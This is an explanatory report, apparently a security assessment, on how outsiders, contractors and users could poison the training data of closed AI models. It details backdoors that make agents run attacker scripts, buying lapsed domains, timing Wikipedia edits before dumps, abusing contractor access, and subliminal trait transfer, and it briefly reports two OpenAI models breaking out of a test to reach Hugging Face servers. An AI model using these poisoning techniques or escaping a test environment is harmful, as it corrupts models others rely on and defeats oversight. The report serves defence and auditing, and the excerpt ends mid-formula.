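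The amount and kind of clean data also mattered, although the results so far fit the idea that the number of poisoned examples is what counts. With the 600 poisoned examples held fixed, adding clean ones could strengthen the effect, and the persona hardly ever appeared when poison made up 60% or more of the data. The model learned the persona when the clean examples resembled the poisoned ones, and almost never when they were general instructions. This gives a company little reassurance, because adding clean data that resembled the poison helped the attacker, and an outsider who can't see the dataset wouldn't know which kind it holds.

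Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding test so far in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining text, which totaled 100 billion tokens, and then put each model through the later training that turns it into an agent. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script of the attacker's choosing. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter model downloaded and ran the script at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of requests containing a file path with a certain company's name. The rate was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, both trained on the same amount of text.

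A rare string of characters was a much less effective trigger, at 10.5% for the largest model. The researchers placed the string in a block of extra text beside an unrelated task, whereas the file path was part of the request. A rare trigger may be easy to plant without being the most effective.

Hu and colleagues then reduced the amount of poison for the rare string, using one run at each level. Success fell from 20.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The lowest rate meant 2,500 documents totalling about 500,000 tokens. This was slightly more text than the 420,000 tokens that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier experiments, but it had very little effect on this harder behaviour, measured after post-training. Since the training data stayed at 100 billion tokens, the number of poisoned documents and their share of the data fell together, so this test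 can't show which caused the drop.

Treating 250 poisoned documents as a safety threshold for a commercial model would therefore be a mistake. A backdoor that makes an agent act for the attacker may take thousands or hundreds of thousands of documents, and nobody has published the figure for a model of GPT-6 Astra's size. But a company also can't conclude that its model is safe just because outsiders wrote only a thousandth of a per cent of the training data.

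### Getting the samples in

Souly and colleagues' result removes the argument that closed datasets are safe because outsiders could never supply enough poisoned samples, but it doesn't affect the argument that outsiders can't get any in at all. Anthropic itself argues that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting material they control into a training set, and much less by the number of samples. It says that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned web page could simply make the page longer.

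Anthropic was defending its decision to publish the results, so it had an interest in saying that they don't help attackers much, but its argument is largely right. Learning that 250 documents would be enough doesn't help an attacker who can't add any, or one who can add as many as they like. The remark about the longer page is less certain, because the experiments scattered the poison through the training text, and Souly and colleagues found that packing it together made it less efficient. A filter could also remove all the poison by removing that one page. The result matters most to attackers who can place a few hundred or a few thousand samples but could never have reached 0.1%.

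How much this changes depends on the pipeline. If the axle manufacturer has 5,000 photographs, 250 poisoned ones would be one in twenty, a conspicuous share given that the inspectors look at every picture. The figure of 250 also comes from language models, and there's no reason to expect the same one for a crack detector. The fine-tuning results are more worrying for commissioned examples, since one person could write 50 to 90 of them in the course of ordinary work. Users' ratings seem to follow a similar pattern.

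For web text, the attacker has to allow for pages that never reach the training run. If a fraction p of them gets through, an attacker who needs 250 documents must publish about 250/p:

- If half get through, 500 pages.
- If one in a hundred gets through, 25,000 pages.
- If none get through, no number is enough.

Ordinary quality filters may not lower p much more for poisoned pages than for clean ones. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compared several published sets of poisoned text with clean versions of the same material and found that the share surviving common filters differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. A poisoned page that reads like a normal one therefore has roughly the same chance of inclusion. For a developer that trains on the web, that chance is more useful to know than the percentage of its data that outsiders wrote.

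## Public web pages inside private datasets

A dataset that no outsider can access can still contain web pages that outsiders wrote. Hundreds of papers had studied what poisoned samples do inside a training set, but few had asked how an attacker would get them into a large one. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this with datasets that anyone can download. The first requires the attacker to know which web addresses a dataset lists, and the second requires them to know when somebody will copy a page. A company can keep its list of addresses private, but it can't hide a copying schedule that somebody else publishes.

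### Changing a page after somebody has listed it

Many large public image datasets contain no images. The maintainer publishes a list of web addresses, each with a caption, and anyone who wants to train on the images downloads them from those addresses. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion images. They would fill several hundred terabytes, and handing out copies could also raise copyright and privacy problems. The list stays the same after publication, but the images at those addresses may not. The attack has four steps:

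1. The maintainer's software visits an address, finds a harmless picture, and records the address and the caption.
2. The website's owner stops paying for its domain name, and the registration lapses.
3. The attacker registers the domain and puts a different picture at the same address.
4. A company downloads the dataset and receives the attacker's picture with the original caption.

Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the company see different things at the same address. The attacker can't change the captions, but can choose domains whose pictures have useful ones. The attacker also doesn't need to know when a company will download the data, since the poison stays in place as long as they keep the domain.

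To estimate the cost, the researchers looked for lapsed domains in ten datasets, checked which were for sale, and ranked them by pictures per dollar. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M (about 41,000 pictures) or COYO-700M (about 75,000) for 60 dollars a year or less. For 1,000 dollars, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or 0.10% of COYO-700M. Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released, because collecting it took nearly a year and some of the earliest domains had lapsed by then.

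The attack only affects companies that download the pictures after the attacker takes over the domains. To check whether anyone still downloaded them, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They ignored visitors who fetched only some of the listed pictures or mostly requested other files, and still counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They answered every request with an error message, so they poisoned no data.

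On their own machines, they replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025%) in a copy of LAION-400M, choosing pictures hosted on domains that cost no more than $1,000 in total. A model trained on the altered copy gave one chosen picture the label the attacker wanted in 60% of attempts. In a second test, they tried to make an image generator's safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

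The proposed fix is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The maintainer publishes a hash of each picture alongside its address, and the company discards any download that doesn't match. Six datasets, including LAION-400M, have adopted this. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the download program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. COYO-700M uses a looser hash that tolerates small changes to a picture, which an attacker can exploit. Three large datasets released after the researchers first published their findings had no hashes.

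Strict checking discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Websites often resize or recompress their pictures, so a company that enforced the check would throw away 1.8 million pictures, most of them probably harmless. Hashes also help only if companies check them. Two older datasets of faces already had hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, the researchers found only one script per dataset that could check them. Checking hashes also can't detect a picture that was already poisoned when the maintainer listed it.

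### Editing Wikipedia shortly before a copy

An attacker can't buy Wikipedia's domain, but can edit its articles. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and offers developers complete copies instead. When Carlini and colleagues studied it, Wikipedia copied its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random time is unlikely to reach a training set. But an edit made just before an article is copied stays in that copy permanently, even if an editor reverts it on the live site ten minutes later. The researchers call this frontrunning.

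The whole English edition takes nearly a day to copy, so the attacker has to predict when the software will reach a particular article. It works through the articles in order of their ID numbers, divided among several parallel jobs, and at much the same pace each time. The attacker can therefore use the previous copy as a timetable:

t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev)

Here t_0 is the time the new copy starts, t_i is the time the software will reach article i, and the other two are the same times for the previous copy. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, publishes the start times but not the time for each article, which the attacker can estimate from the public record of edits. The software reached an article after any edit that appears in the previous copy and before any edit that is missing from it. Edits to neighbouring articles narrow the interval further.

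With this method, the researchers could predict the time of the copy to within about an hour. Around 32% of reversions took longer than that. They then looked for the best moment to make a malicious edit, which had to be before the copy but late enough to give editors little time to undo the change. At the best moment, at least 6.5% of malicious edits would have made it into the copy.

This means an attacker who edited every article once would poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely, since Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusers. The figure is more useful as a success rate per edit, about one in fifteen. At that rate, someone who wanted 250 poisoned articles in one copy would need roughly 3,800 edits in under a day, and editors would surely notice. An attacker who wanted only a few articles could do better by choosing obscure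 ones and trying again after each reversion. Smaller editions of Wikipedia are often easier targets. The median success rate across the other languages studied was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%.

All these figures come from records of past edits. The researchers thought it would be unethical to vandalise Wikipedia to test them, so nobody knows how well the attack would work against editors watching for it.

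Carlini and colleagues suggested two changes to the copying process. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimate would protect 89.5% of articles from a randomly timed edit, because editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. It could also hold each copy back for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. About half of the reversions happened within five minutes and 90% within a day. Neither change would stop an edit too subtle for editors to recognise as malicious. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but Carlini and colleagues don't report that Wikipedia adopted either change.

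### What a private list hides

Both attacks rely on public information. In the first, the attacker can look up every address because the maintainer has published the list. If a company compiles its own list and keeps it private, an attacker can still buy a lapsed domain, but can't tell whether the list includes it or which domains would bring the most pages per dollar. The price of 60 dollars for 0.01% therefore doesn't apply to a closed dataset.

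The company can block this route more reliably by saving the contents of each page when its crawler first visits. An attacker who bought the domain later couldn't change the saved copy, but could affect the next crawl. Common Crawl saves pages this way, so a developer that uses one of its old releases gets the pages as they were when crawled. A company that fills a private dataset from LAION's public list gets no protection from keeping the result private, because anyone can look up the addresses. It needs the hashes as much as a university does.

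Even when the list is private, an attacker can learn something about what the company collects. Carlini and colleagues used the requests that reached their own domains to recognise people downloading the public datasets. Commercial crawlers leave similar traces. OpenAI publishes the name and internet addresses of its crawler, GPTBot, so any website owner can check the server's records to see whether GPTBot has fetched a page. An attacker can't tell from these records whether the page survived filtering or reached a training run, but can use them to decide which pages are worth continuing with. A dishonest site owner could also recognise the crawler and send it a different page from the one people see, so an employee who later opened the address in a browser would find nothing wrong.

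Secrecy protects less against frontrunning. A developer that uses Wikipedia's official copies gets the same files as everyone else, made on the same public schedule, but it can hide which copy it uses. If editors revert a malicious edit soon after a copy is made, only that copy will contain the poison, so the attacker has to guess which month's copy the developer will use or repeat the attack. The developer could also compare several copies and discard passages that appear in only one, though it would lose some genuine recent edits. If nobody notices the malicious edit, it stays in every later copy and the attacker doesn't need to time it.

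Wikipedia also makes up a much smaller part of training data than it once did. It supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, a Google language model from 2018, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later public collection of text. Most of a modern dataset comes from the wider web, where an attacker can put up a new page and leave it there. Carlini and colleagues consider such pages harder to defend against, because there is no trusted earlier version to compare them with and no editor to revert them. They mention the option of trusting material only if it appears on many websites. The attacker would then need to control many sites, but a developer that applied the rule strictly would also lose most of what only one site has published.

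### What developers say they collect

Until recently, outsiders knew very little about which of these sources commercial developers used. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* complained that OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their training data. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI still hadn't published the summaries that EU law requires. OpenAI and Google have since done so, and enforcement began on 2 August.

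The official form asks for a good deal of detail. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a large developer should give the domain names that make up the top 10% by amount of content scraped. Smaller companies can give the top 5% or the top 1,000. But the notice also describes this as a summary "in a summarised narrative form" that should protect trade secrets, and developers have taken the hint. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, describes the websites only by sector, and OpenAI and Anthropic give little more:

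| Model | Public collections named | Kinds of website crawled | Period of collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Common Crawl | Academic, patent and technical repositories; legal and government resources; document-sharing services; community and general-interest sites; regional portals | About March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Common Crawl, and unnamed datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face | Technical documentation; open-source software; reference sites; document-sharing sites; mathematics sites | March 2024 to July 2026 |
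| Gemini 3 Pro family | None | Educational, government, legal and research sites | Only a knowledge cut-off of January 2025 |

An attacker can learn a fair amount from these descriptions. Anyone can upload a file to a typical document-sharing service, post on a typical community site, or publish open-source software. OpenAI and Anthropic both list document-sharing sites among their most relevant sources. Neither names Wikipedia, though "reference" material could easily include it. Open Future argues that the major developers draw on much the same public data. If that is right, an attacker who places material on a few popular sites could reach several developers without knowing any company's list.

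The summaries also help date the material. GPT-6 Astra's crawled data begins more than two years before OpenAI was founded, so some of it presumably comes from older archives. Outsiders can't add to a page that an archive saved in 2013, but collection continued until May 2026, so even an attacker who started recently had plenty of time.

The AI Accountability Lab found that most developers that cite Common Crawl don't say which release they used, so an attacker can't tell whether a page was published too late to be included. A full list of scraped domains would be more useful to an attacker, who could look for lapsed registrations and buy the domains that the crawler was likely to visit again. The European Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they have scraped a particular domain, and an attacker who owned the domain could ask the same question.

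That drawback isn't a good reason to keep every source secret. A developer can publish its list and still guard against lapsed domains by saving pages when it first collects them and checking whether a site has changed hands. Some developers disclose much more. AIAL's running assessment, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives the French company Pleias the top grade for both transparency and usefulness, while GPT-6 Astra's summary gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

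The limits that developers describe for their crawlers do little to prevent poisoning. The companies say that their crawlers respect robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner can tell crawlers to stay away, and OpenAI and Anthropic say that theirs don't bypass paywalls or passwords. These rules protect owners who don't want their pages used, but an attacker wants to be crawled and only has to publish pages without such restrictions. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* also describes filters for spam, hate speech, adult content and sites that aggregate personal information, but a plausible page about an invented subject needn't fall into any of these categories.

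### Attempts on real systems

A chatbot that repeats a planted falsehood may have learned it in training or just found it in a web search. Only the first is data poisoning. If the attacker takes the page down, a chatbot that relied on search should soon stop repeating the falsehood, but one that learned it in training may continue until the company retrains it. Researchers can try to tell which happened by asking again with search switched off, and by asking a model trained before the page existed.

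News reports often don't distinguish between a model training on a web page and a chatbot finding it by searching. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, by the security expert Schneier, quotes a technology reporter who spent 20 minutes writing a false article on his own website about which tech journalists were best at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots, including Google's Gemini, were repeating the story. They had almost certainly found the page by searching, although Schneier presents this as a case of poisoned training data. A day is far too short for a model to be trained on the page and released. Even GPT-6 Astra, with unusually fresh data, came out four weeks after OpenAI had finished collecting it. The experiment shows how easily a single page can mislead a chatbot on a subject that nobody else has written about,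 but it isn't evidence of what the models had learned in training.

The same difficulty affects the evidence on the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The sites seem to attract few human readers, so some researchers suspect that their operators publish partly for AI crawlers. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. Some of the chatbots cited the network's own articles, which suggests they found them through live search. Later that year, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found much lower rates and suggested that chatbots drew on the network mainly when they could find little else on a subject. The network has published enough for crawlers to find, and its material has reached users through search.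 But neither test shows that any model learned the claims in training, and researchers have only inferred that the operators intend to influence models.

Futurism reported on 12 January 2026 that Poison Fountain, a project started the previous week, explicitly aimed to get AI companies' crawlers to collect data that would damage those companies' models. The Register, a technology news site, first reported the story, citing an anonymous source who claimed that the project's members worked for major US AI companies. The organisers ask website operators to pass poisoned material to crawlers, including computer code with subtle mistakes. Futurism left open whether AI companies could simply filter it out.

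TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a movement that hopes to make such chatbots useless, and warns of a huge risk of collateral damage. The attempt is real, but there is no public evidence that it has changed a commercial model, through training or search. The organisers want to make models worse in general, which takes far more material than planting a single backdoor. They also have to distribute the poison openly to recruit volunteers, which lets developers collect samples and look for similar pages.

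Carlini and colleagues looked for earlier attacks of the kind they had invented. They searched two public datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In Conceptual Captions 3M, they found one such domain, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 183 million pictures had changed since the dataset's release. They examined a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. They could have missed attacks, because they checked only a sample and a careful attacker could make a poisoned picture look much like the original.

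The public record confirms that developers of commercial models train on web pages outsiders can write, that some outsiders are trying to exploit this, and that planted pages can mislead chatbots through live search. None of these cases includes a test showing that an outsider's web page changed what a commercial model learned.

The lack of publicly reported attacks offers limited reassurance. An attacker with a working backdoor has good reason to keep its trigger secret, and a company that finds one may prefer not to announce it. Outside researchers can't check for themselves. They could search LAION-400M for lapsed domains because they had its list of web addresses, but only the company can run that search on a closed dataset.

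## Suppliers, contractors and staff who can change the data

Much of a language model's most carefully made training data was never on the web. Developers pay people to write example answers, compare outputs and build practice tasks, and they use other models to generate text. Closure looks more protective here than for crawled pages because an attacker can't reach this material by buying a lapsed domain or editing an article, but many of the people who produce it don't work for the developer.

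### Who writes it and who checks it

| Material | Who can write to it | Usual checks |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers, including experts' answers | Hired writers and professionals, and anyone who gets into their accounts | A second worker or the supplier's staff reread some or all of it |
| Paid ratings | Workers who choose between a model's answers | Several workers rate the same answers, and some have a known correct rating |
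| Training tasks | The programmers who write the task and the program that scores it, and the authors of any outside code | Programmers run good and bad solutions through the scoring program |
| Generated text | Whoever influenced the generating model or wrote its prompts | Automatic filters, or ratings by another model |
| Recordings of staff at work | The staff, and people whose messages or pages appear on their screens | Varies |

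Developers publish little about these checks, so the last column describes common practice, and an assessor has to ask what a particular company does.

A single supplier can involve many people. Mercor, a San Francisco company, recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other professionals to produce training data for AI developers. It hired about 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам*, a Russian report on lawsuits against the company. Mercor (2026) says it works with nearly five million experts.

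Mercor doesn't tell contractors whose model they are training, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI to Do Human Jobs*. This makes it harder for a dishonest contractor to target a particular company. But a contractor could put a rare trigger into the data for any project they were given, and later try it on each public chatbot.

The type of work also limits what a contractor can do. Someone who writes both a question and its answer controls the trigger and the response, as someone who writes a web page does. A contractor who only rates answers can only favour one that the model has already produced. Whoever writes a scoring program may have the most influence, because the program determines what the model is rewarded for each time it attempts the task.

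Reviewers don't need to read everything to come across a poisoned sample. If a contractor submits m of them and a reviewer rereads a random fraction q of all the work, the chance that the reviewer sees at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^m.

If a contractor poisons 50 samples and a reviewer rereads a tenth of the work, the chance that the reviewer sees at least one poisoned sample is about 99.5%, and they would see five on average. They might still not notice anything wrong. A plainly wrong answer would probably lead to a closer look at the contractor's other work, but a sensible answer to a question with one odd word in it might not.

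A company's own staff can contribute data without meaning to. In April 2026, Meta began recording the keystrokes, mouse movements and screens of its US employees to teach its models to use computers, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Halts Employee Tracking Initiative MCI Amid Privacy Breach*. In June, it discovered that everyone at the company could access the databases holding the recordings. Engineers released a fix within four hours, but it didn't work, and Meta suspended the programme. Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed the data, and it's unclear from the report whether they could have changed it. But the recorded employees were all adding to the data by working, and in principle so was anyone outside Meta whose email or web page they opened.

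### The Mercor breach

In March 2026, hackers attacked Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) suggests that they first used Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran on their own code, to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. They then uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install Python software. These versions were available for about 40 minutes. The added code searched any computer that installed one for passwords, cloud keys and database credentials, and sent them to the hackers. The attack didn't affect users who had set their installation to stay on an earlier version.

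LiteLLM dates the upload to 10:39 UTC on 24 March. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives 27 March, but LiteLLM was already publishing updates on the incident by then.

By 1 April, Mercor had confirmed that the attack had reached it, the first victim to do so officially according to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have stolen Mercor's data and published samples. As Nolan reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026), these appeared to include Slack data, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor's spokesperson didn't immediately answer questions from The Record, a security news site, about the gang's claims. Mercor published its own findings on 25 June, and they leave several of the larger claims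 unconfirmed:

| | What Mercor confirmed | What others claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Amount stolen | No figure | About 4 terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code and a 211-gigabyte user database (Lapsus$) |
| People affected | A "very limited subset" of its experts | More than 40,000 (a lawsuit) |
| Customers' information | "Very limited" impact | Possibly how developers select data, label it and train on it (press reports) |

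Some of these statements are compatible. For instance, 40,000 people would be less than 1% of five million experts.

Mercor's customers reacted differently to the breach. Meta paused its work with Mercor, as a spokesperson confirmed in April (PYMNTS, *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, 2026). The same article reports at least seven class-action lawsuits. Meta later ended the work altogether after a security review (Teiss, *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*). OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data (TechRepublic, *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, 2026). In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers. Mercor said in a June statement that "all frontier labs have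 increased their work with us", which is hard to reconcile with Meta's pause unless Mercor was counting only the customers that stayed.

The theft is not evidence that anyone altered training data. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, and none of these accounts mentions a changed file. Lapsus$ also had little reason to change one, because an extortion gang makes money by announcing what it has stolen, whereas someone planting a backdoor would not want the supplier to notice.

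But the hackers may have been able to alter data. The malicious code stole credentials, and if one of the stolen keys allowed changes to stored training data, the hackers could have made them until Mercor cancelled the key. In its statement, Mercor says it now changes its keys regularly and has audited the outside software it uses, but it doesn't mention comparing its data with earlier copies. It also says many customers run the work on their own platforms, so Mercor's keys alone might not have given the hackers access to the data there.

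### What a thief could learn

The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Wired, says the breach may have exposed data selection criteria, labelling protocols and training strategies, and treats this mainly as a gift to competitors. The same information would also help someone who wanted to poison a model later, because it would answer questions that an outsider otherwise has to guess at:

- Selection criteria show which samples a developer discards, so an attacker can write samples that it will keep.
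- Labelling protocols show how honest workers will label or rate a given sample.
- Examples of the data show its usual format and length. A large enough collection would also show whether a trigger is rare and how much honest material covers a subject.
- Records about workers show whose account would be worth taking over, or who might accept a bribe.

The attacker needn't be the original thief, since Lapsus$ began auctioning the data on dark-web forums, according to The Next Web. Several developers used Mercor at the same time, so one theft could have exposed information about all of them.

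The stolen information alone does not let an attacker add a sample. The attacker would still have to get hired, take over a worker's account or publish something that the developer collects. Getting hired may be the easiest of these at a supplier that takes on tens of thousands of people a year. A developer can make the stolen information less useful by changing its criteria, but it first has to learn of the theft.

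### Documents and keys that let outsiders write

In several earlier cases, outsiders could have changed training material without breaking in. Scale AI, another large data supplier, ran projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files Through ‘Incredibly Janky’ Document Practices* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Business Insider found 85 such documents in 2025, some of them editable. The documents included at least seven instruction manuals for work on Google's chatbot, labelled audio clips for Meta and a set of 700 prompts for xAI. Some still carried Google's branding, so contractors could have seen whose model they were training. Other files listed contractors' email addresses beside labels such as "high quality" and "cheating".

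Editing the instructions could poison more data than editing a single example. If an attacker changed a manual's rule on how to answer a certain kind of question, every contractor who followed it would unknowingly produce poisoned samples, and reviewers using the same manual would approve them. Ticong doesn't say which manuals were editable or report that anyone tampered with them. A stranger would have needed the link, although a former contractor might have kept it. Scale AI said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly.

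Microsoft exposed a storage account for much longer. Its researchers had put a link on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that others could download their image-recognition models. *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, by the security company Wiz, explains that the link opened the whole account and let anyone who used it overwrite or delete the files. The link was on GitHub from July 2020 until Microsoft disabled it in June 2023, and it was set to work until 2051. Microsoft said that no customer data was exposed (Fortune, 2023), but this doesn't address whether anyone changed a file.

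Wiz also warned that someone could have tampered with the models. They were in a file format that can run code when opened, so an attacker could have infected the computers of everyone who downloaded them. If the axle manufacturer had started from one of these models, an outsider could have tampered with that model even if the company kept its own photographs closed. The storage account would also have looked private to anyone who inspected it. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, keeps no central record of such links and shows their use only if the customer has turned on logging.

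Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, had a similar problem. In November 2023, the security company Lasso found 1,681 working access tokens in public files on Hugging Face and GitHub, where users had left them. SecurityWeek reports that 655 of the tokens allowed changes, including 77 that allowed changes to organisations' accounts. The Decoder adds that Lasso had write access to 14 datasets, and listed poisoning as one of the dangers. These datasets matter to closed pipelines because companies download public data into private collections, and Anthropic names Hugging Face among its sources. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test and accessed Hugging Face's servers, but Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* mentions no changes to its datasets.

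### Why a few samples can matter more in a trusted dataset

The fine-tuning tests suggest that a small dataset isn't more vulnerable to a simple backdoor just because poisoned examples make up a larger share of it. How developers treat data they have paid for matters more.

Developers use most of the data they commission. If a developer keeps nine out of ten commissioned answers, a contractor who writes 60 can expect 54 to reach the model. By comparison, if one web page in a hundred gets through collection and filtering, an attacker who publishes 60 pages can expect only 0.6 of a page to reach it. Developers also often train on small datasets several times. With three passes, the model would process those 54 answers three times each, or 162 samples in total, although a repeated sample probably teaches it less than a new one.

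Commissioned answers also come late in training, so not as much clean data follows to weaken what the model learned from them. They have the same form as the model's eventual use, a request followed by a response, so a poisoned answer can influence the model's behaviour more directly than a poisoned web page can.

There are also fewer honest examples to counteract a false claim that has no trigger, since a developer may have commissioned only 40 answers about the subject. A contractor who wrote 20 of those would supply half of the training data on the subject at that stage.

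Small datasets are also easier to defend, because people can read all of a set of 700 prompts but not ten trillion tokens. Contractors have accounts and get paid, so a supplier can trace a bad sample to its author far more easily than a developer can trace an anonymous web page. This depends on the supplier keeping the records and on the account belonging to the person who used it.

### Text generated by other models

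A developer who has a model write the examples, to avoid dishonest contractors, can still end up with poisoned data. If an attacker has planted a backdoor in that model and the prompts it is given happen to contain the trigger, the bad behaviour will appear in the generated text and the new model can learn it. A careful reader or a filter might catch the bad text.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to it. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything else. Then they fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the remaining numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the fine-tuning. In another test, numbers from a model trained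 to behave badly made a copy more likely to give harmful answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The effect depends on both models starting from the same weights, or very similar ones. It generally disappeared when the researchers used a different base model for the second one. A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why. Suppose both models start from weights θ₀, and the generating model acquires its trait through a small change Δ_T. If J describes how a model's outputs change with its weights, the generating model's outputs differ from the original's by about J Δ_T. Training the second model to imitate them, with squared error and a small learning rate η, first changes its weights by

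Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T.

Multiplying this by the generating model's change gives

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0.

Whatever the text is about, the second model's first training step therefore can't move its weights against the change that produced the trait, and will usually move them partly in the same direction. If the models start from different weights, each has its own J and the inequality no longer has to hold. Real training takes many steps on sampled text, so the argument explains the effect but doesn't guarantee it.

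This condition often holds when developers make several versions of one pretrained model and use text from one version to fine-tune another. It wouldn't normally hold for a model trained from fresh random weights, even if the same company made the model that wrote the text. The coding assistant Composer 2.5 is a less obvious case because it builds on the same open checkpoint as Kimi K2.5. Any text from Kimi K2.5 in Composer's training data would therefore come from a model with the same base, but there is no public evidence that Cursor uses such text.

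The researchers gave the generating model its trait themselves. An outsider would first have to influence that model, and nobody has publicly shown an outsider doing so against a commercial developer. But when the two models share a base, inspecting the generated text isn't enough to clear it, and the developer also has to examine the model that wrote it.

### Records to ask for

An assessor can't reread everything a supplier delivers, but can ask the company for:

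- **Suppliers and subcontractors.** The list should show what each one supplied and for which training stage. It also needs dates, because suppliers change hands. Mercor itself bought another AI-training start-up, Deeptune, in 2026.
- **The author of each sample.** The company should be able to find the worker's account, the reviewer and the version of the instructions they used. It can then count how many samples one person contributed, and remove them all if that person turns out to be dishonest.
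- **Changes to instructions and scoring programs.** The history should show who made each change and who else could have made one.
- **Keys that allow writing.** The company should list each key with its expiry date and a log of its use. The Microsoft case shows why a setting marked "private" isn't enough.
- **Hashes of each delivery.** Taking one on arrival and another before training shows whether anyone changed the files in between, but not whether they were clean when they arrived. LiteLLM made a similar check after its breach, when it compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with its source code and published their hashes.
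- **Findings from past breaches.** These should show which stolen keys could write to training data, and whether anyone compared the data with a copy from before the breach.
- **The origin of generated text.** The company should know which model wrote it, where the prompts came from and whether that model shares a base with the one in training.

If a supplier can't say who wrote a sample, the assessor should assume that anyone with an account there could have written it.

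## Ratings and conversations from ordinary users

Companies that train on data from their own products also take data from anyone who signs up, whereas a hired annotator at least has an account with a supplier and a record of payments. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI models, calls this user data "semi-public" because users create it, even though the company keeps it private.

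Like a contractor who only rates answers, a user who rates a chatbot's replies can only approve or reject what the model has already written.

### From a click to a training sample

After pretraining, OpenAI trains its chat models on good answers from people or existing models, and then uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes replies to prompts, several reward signals score each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In the simplest version, the total score is a weighted sum:

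S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_k s_k

Each s is the score from one signal, such as whether the reply is correct, whether it is safe or whether users like it, and each w is the weight the company gives that signal. OpenAI doesn't disclose these weights or explain how it turns clicks into a score. A common method is to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies people will prefer.

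Other methods train directly on the rated replies. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses single replies that a person has marked good or bad. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies in which a person preferred one to the other. Both start from the same quantity, the change in how likely the model is to write a given reply:

r = log(p_now / p_start)

Here p_start is the probability before this round of training and p_now is the probability at the current step. For each rated reply, KTO minimises

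1 − σ(f · β · (r − d)),

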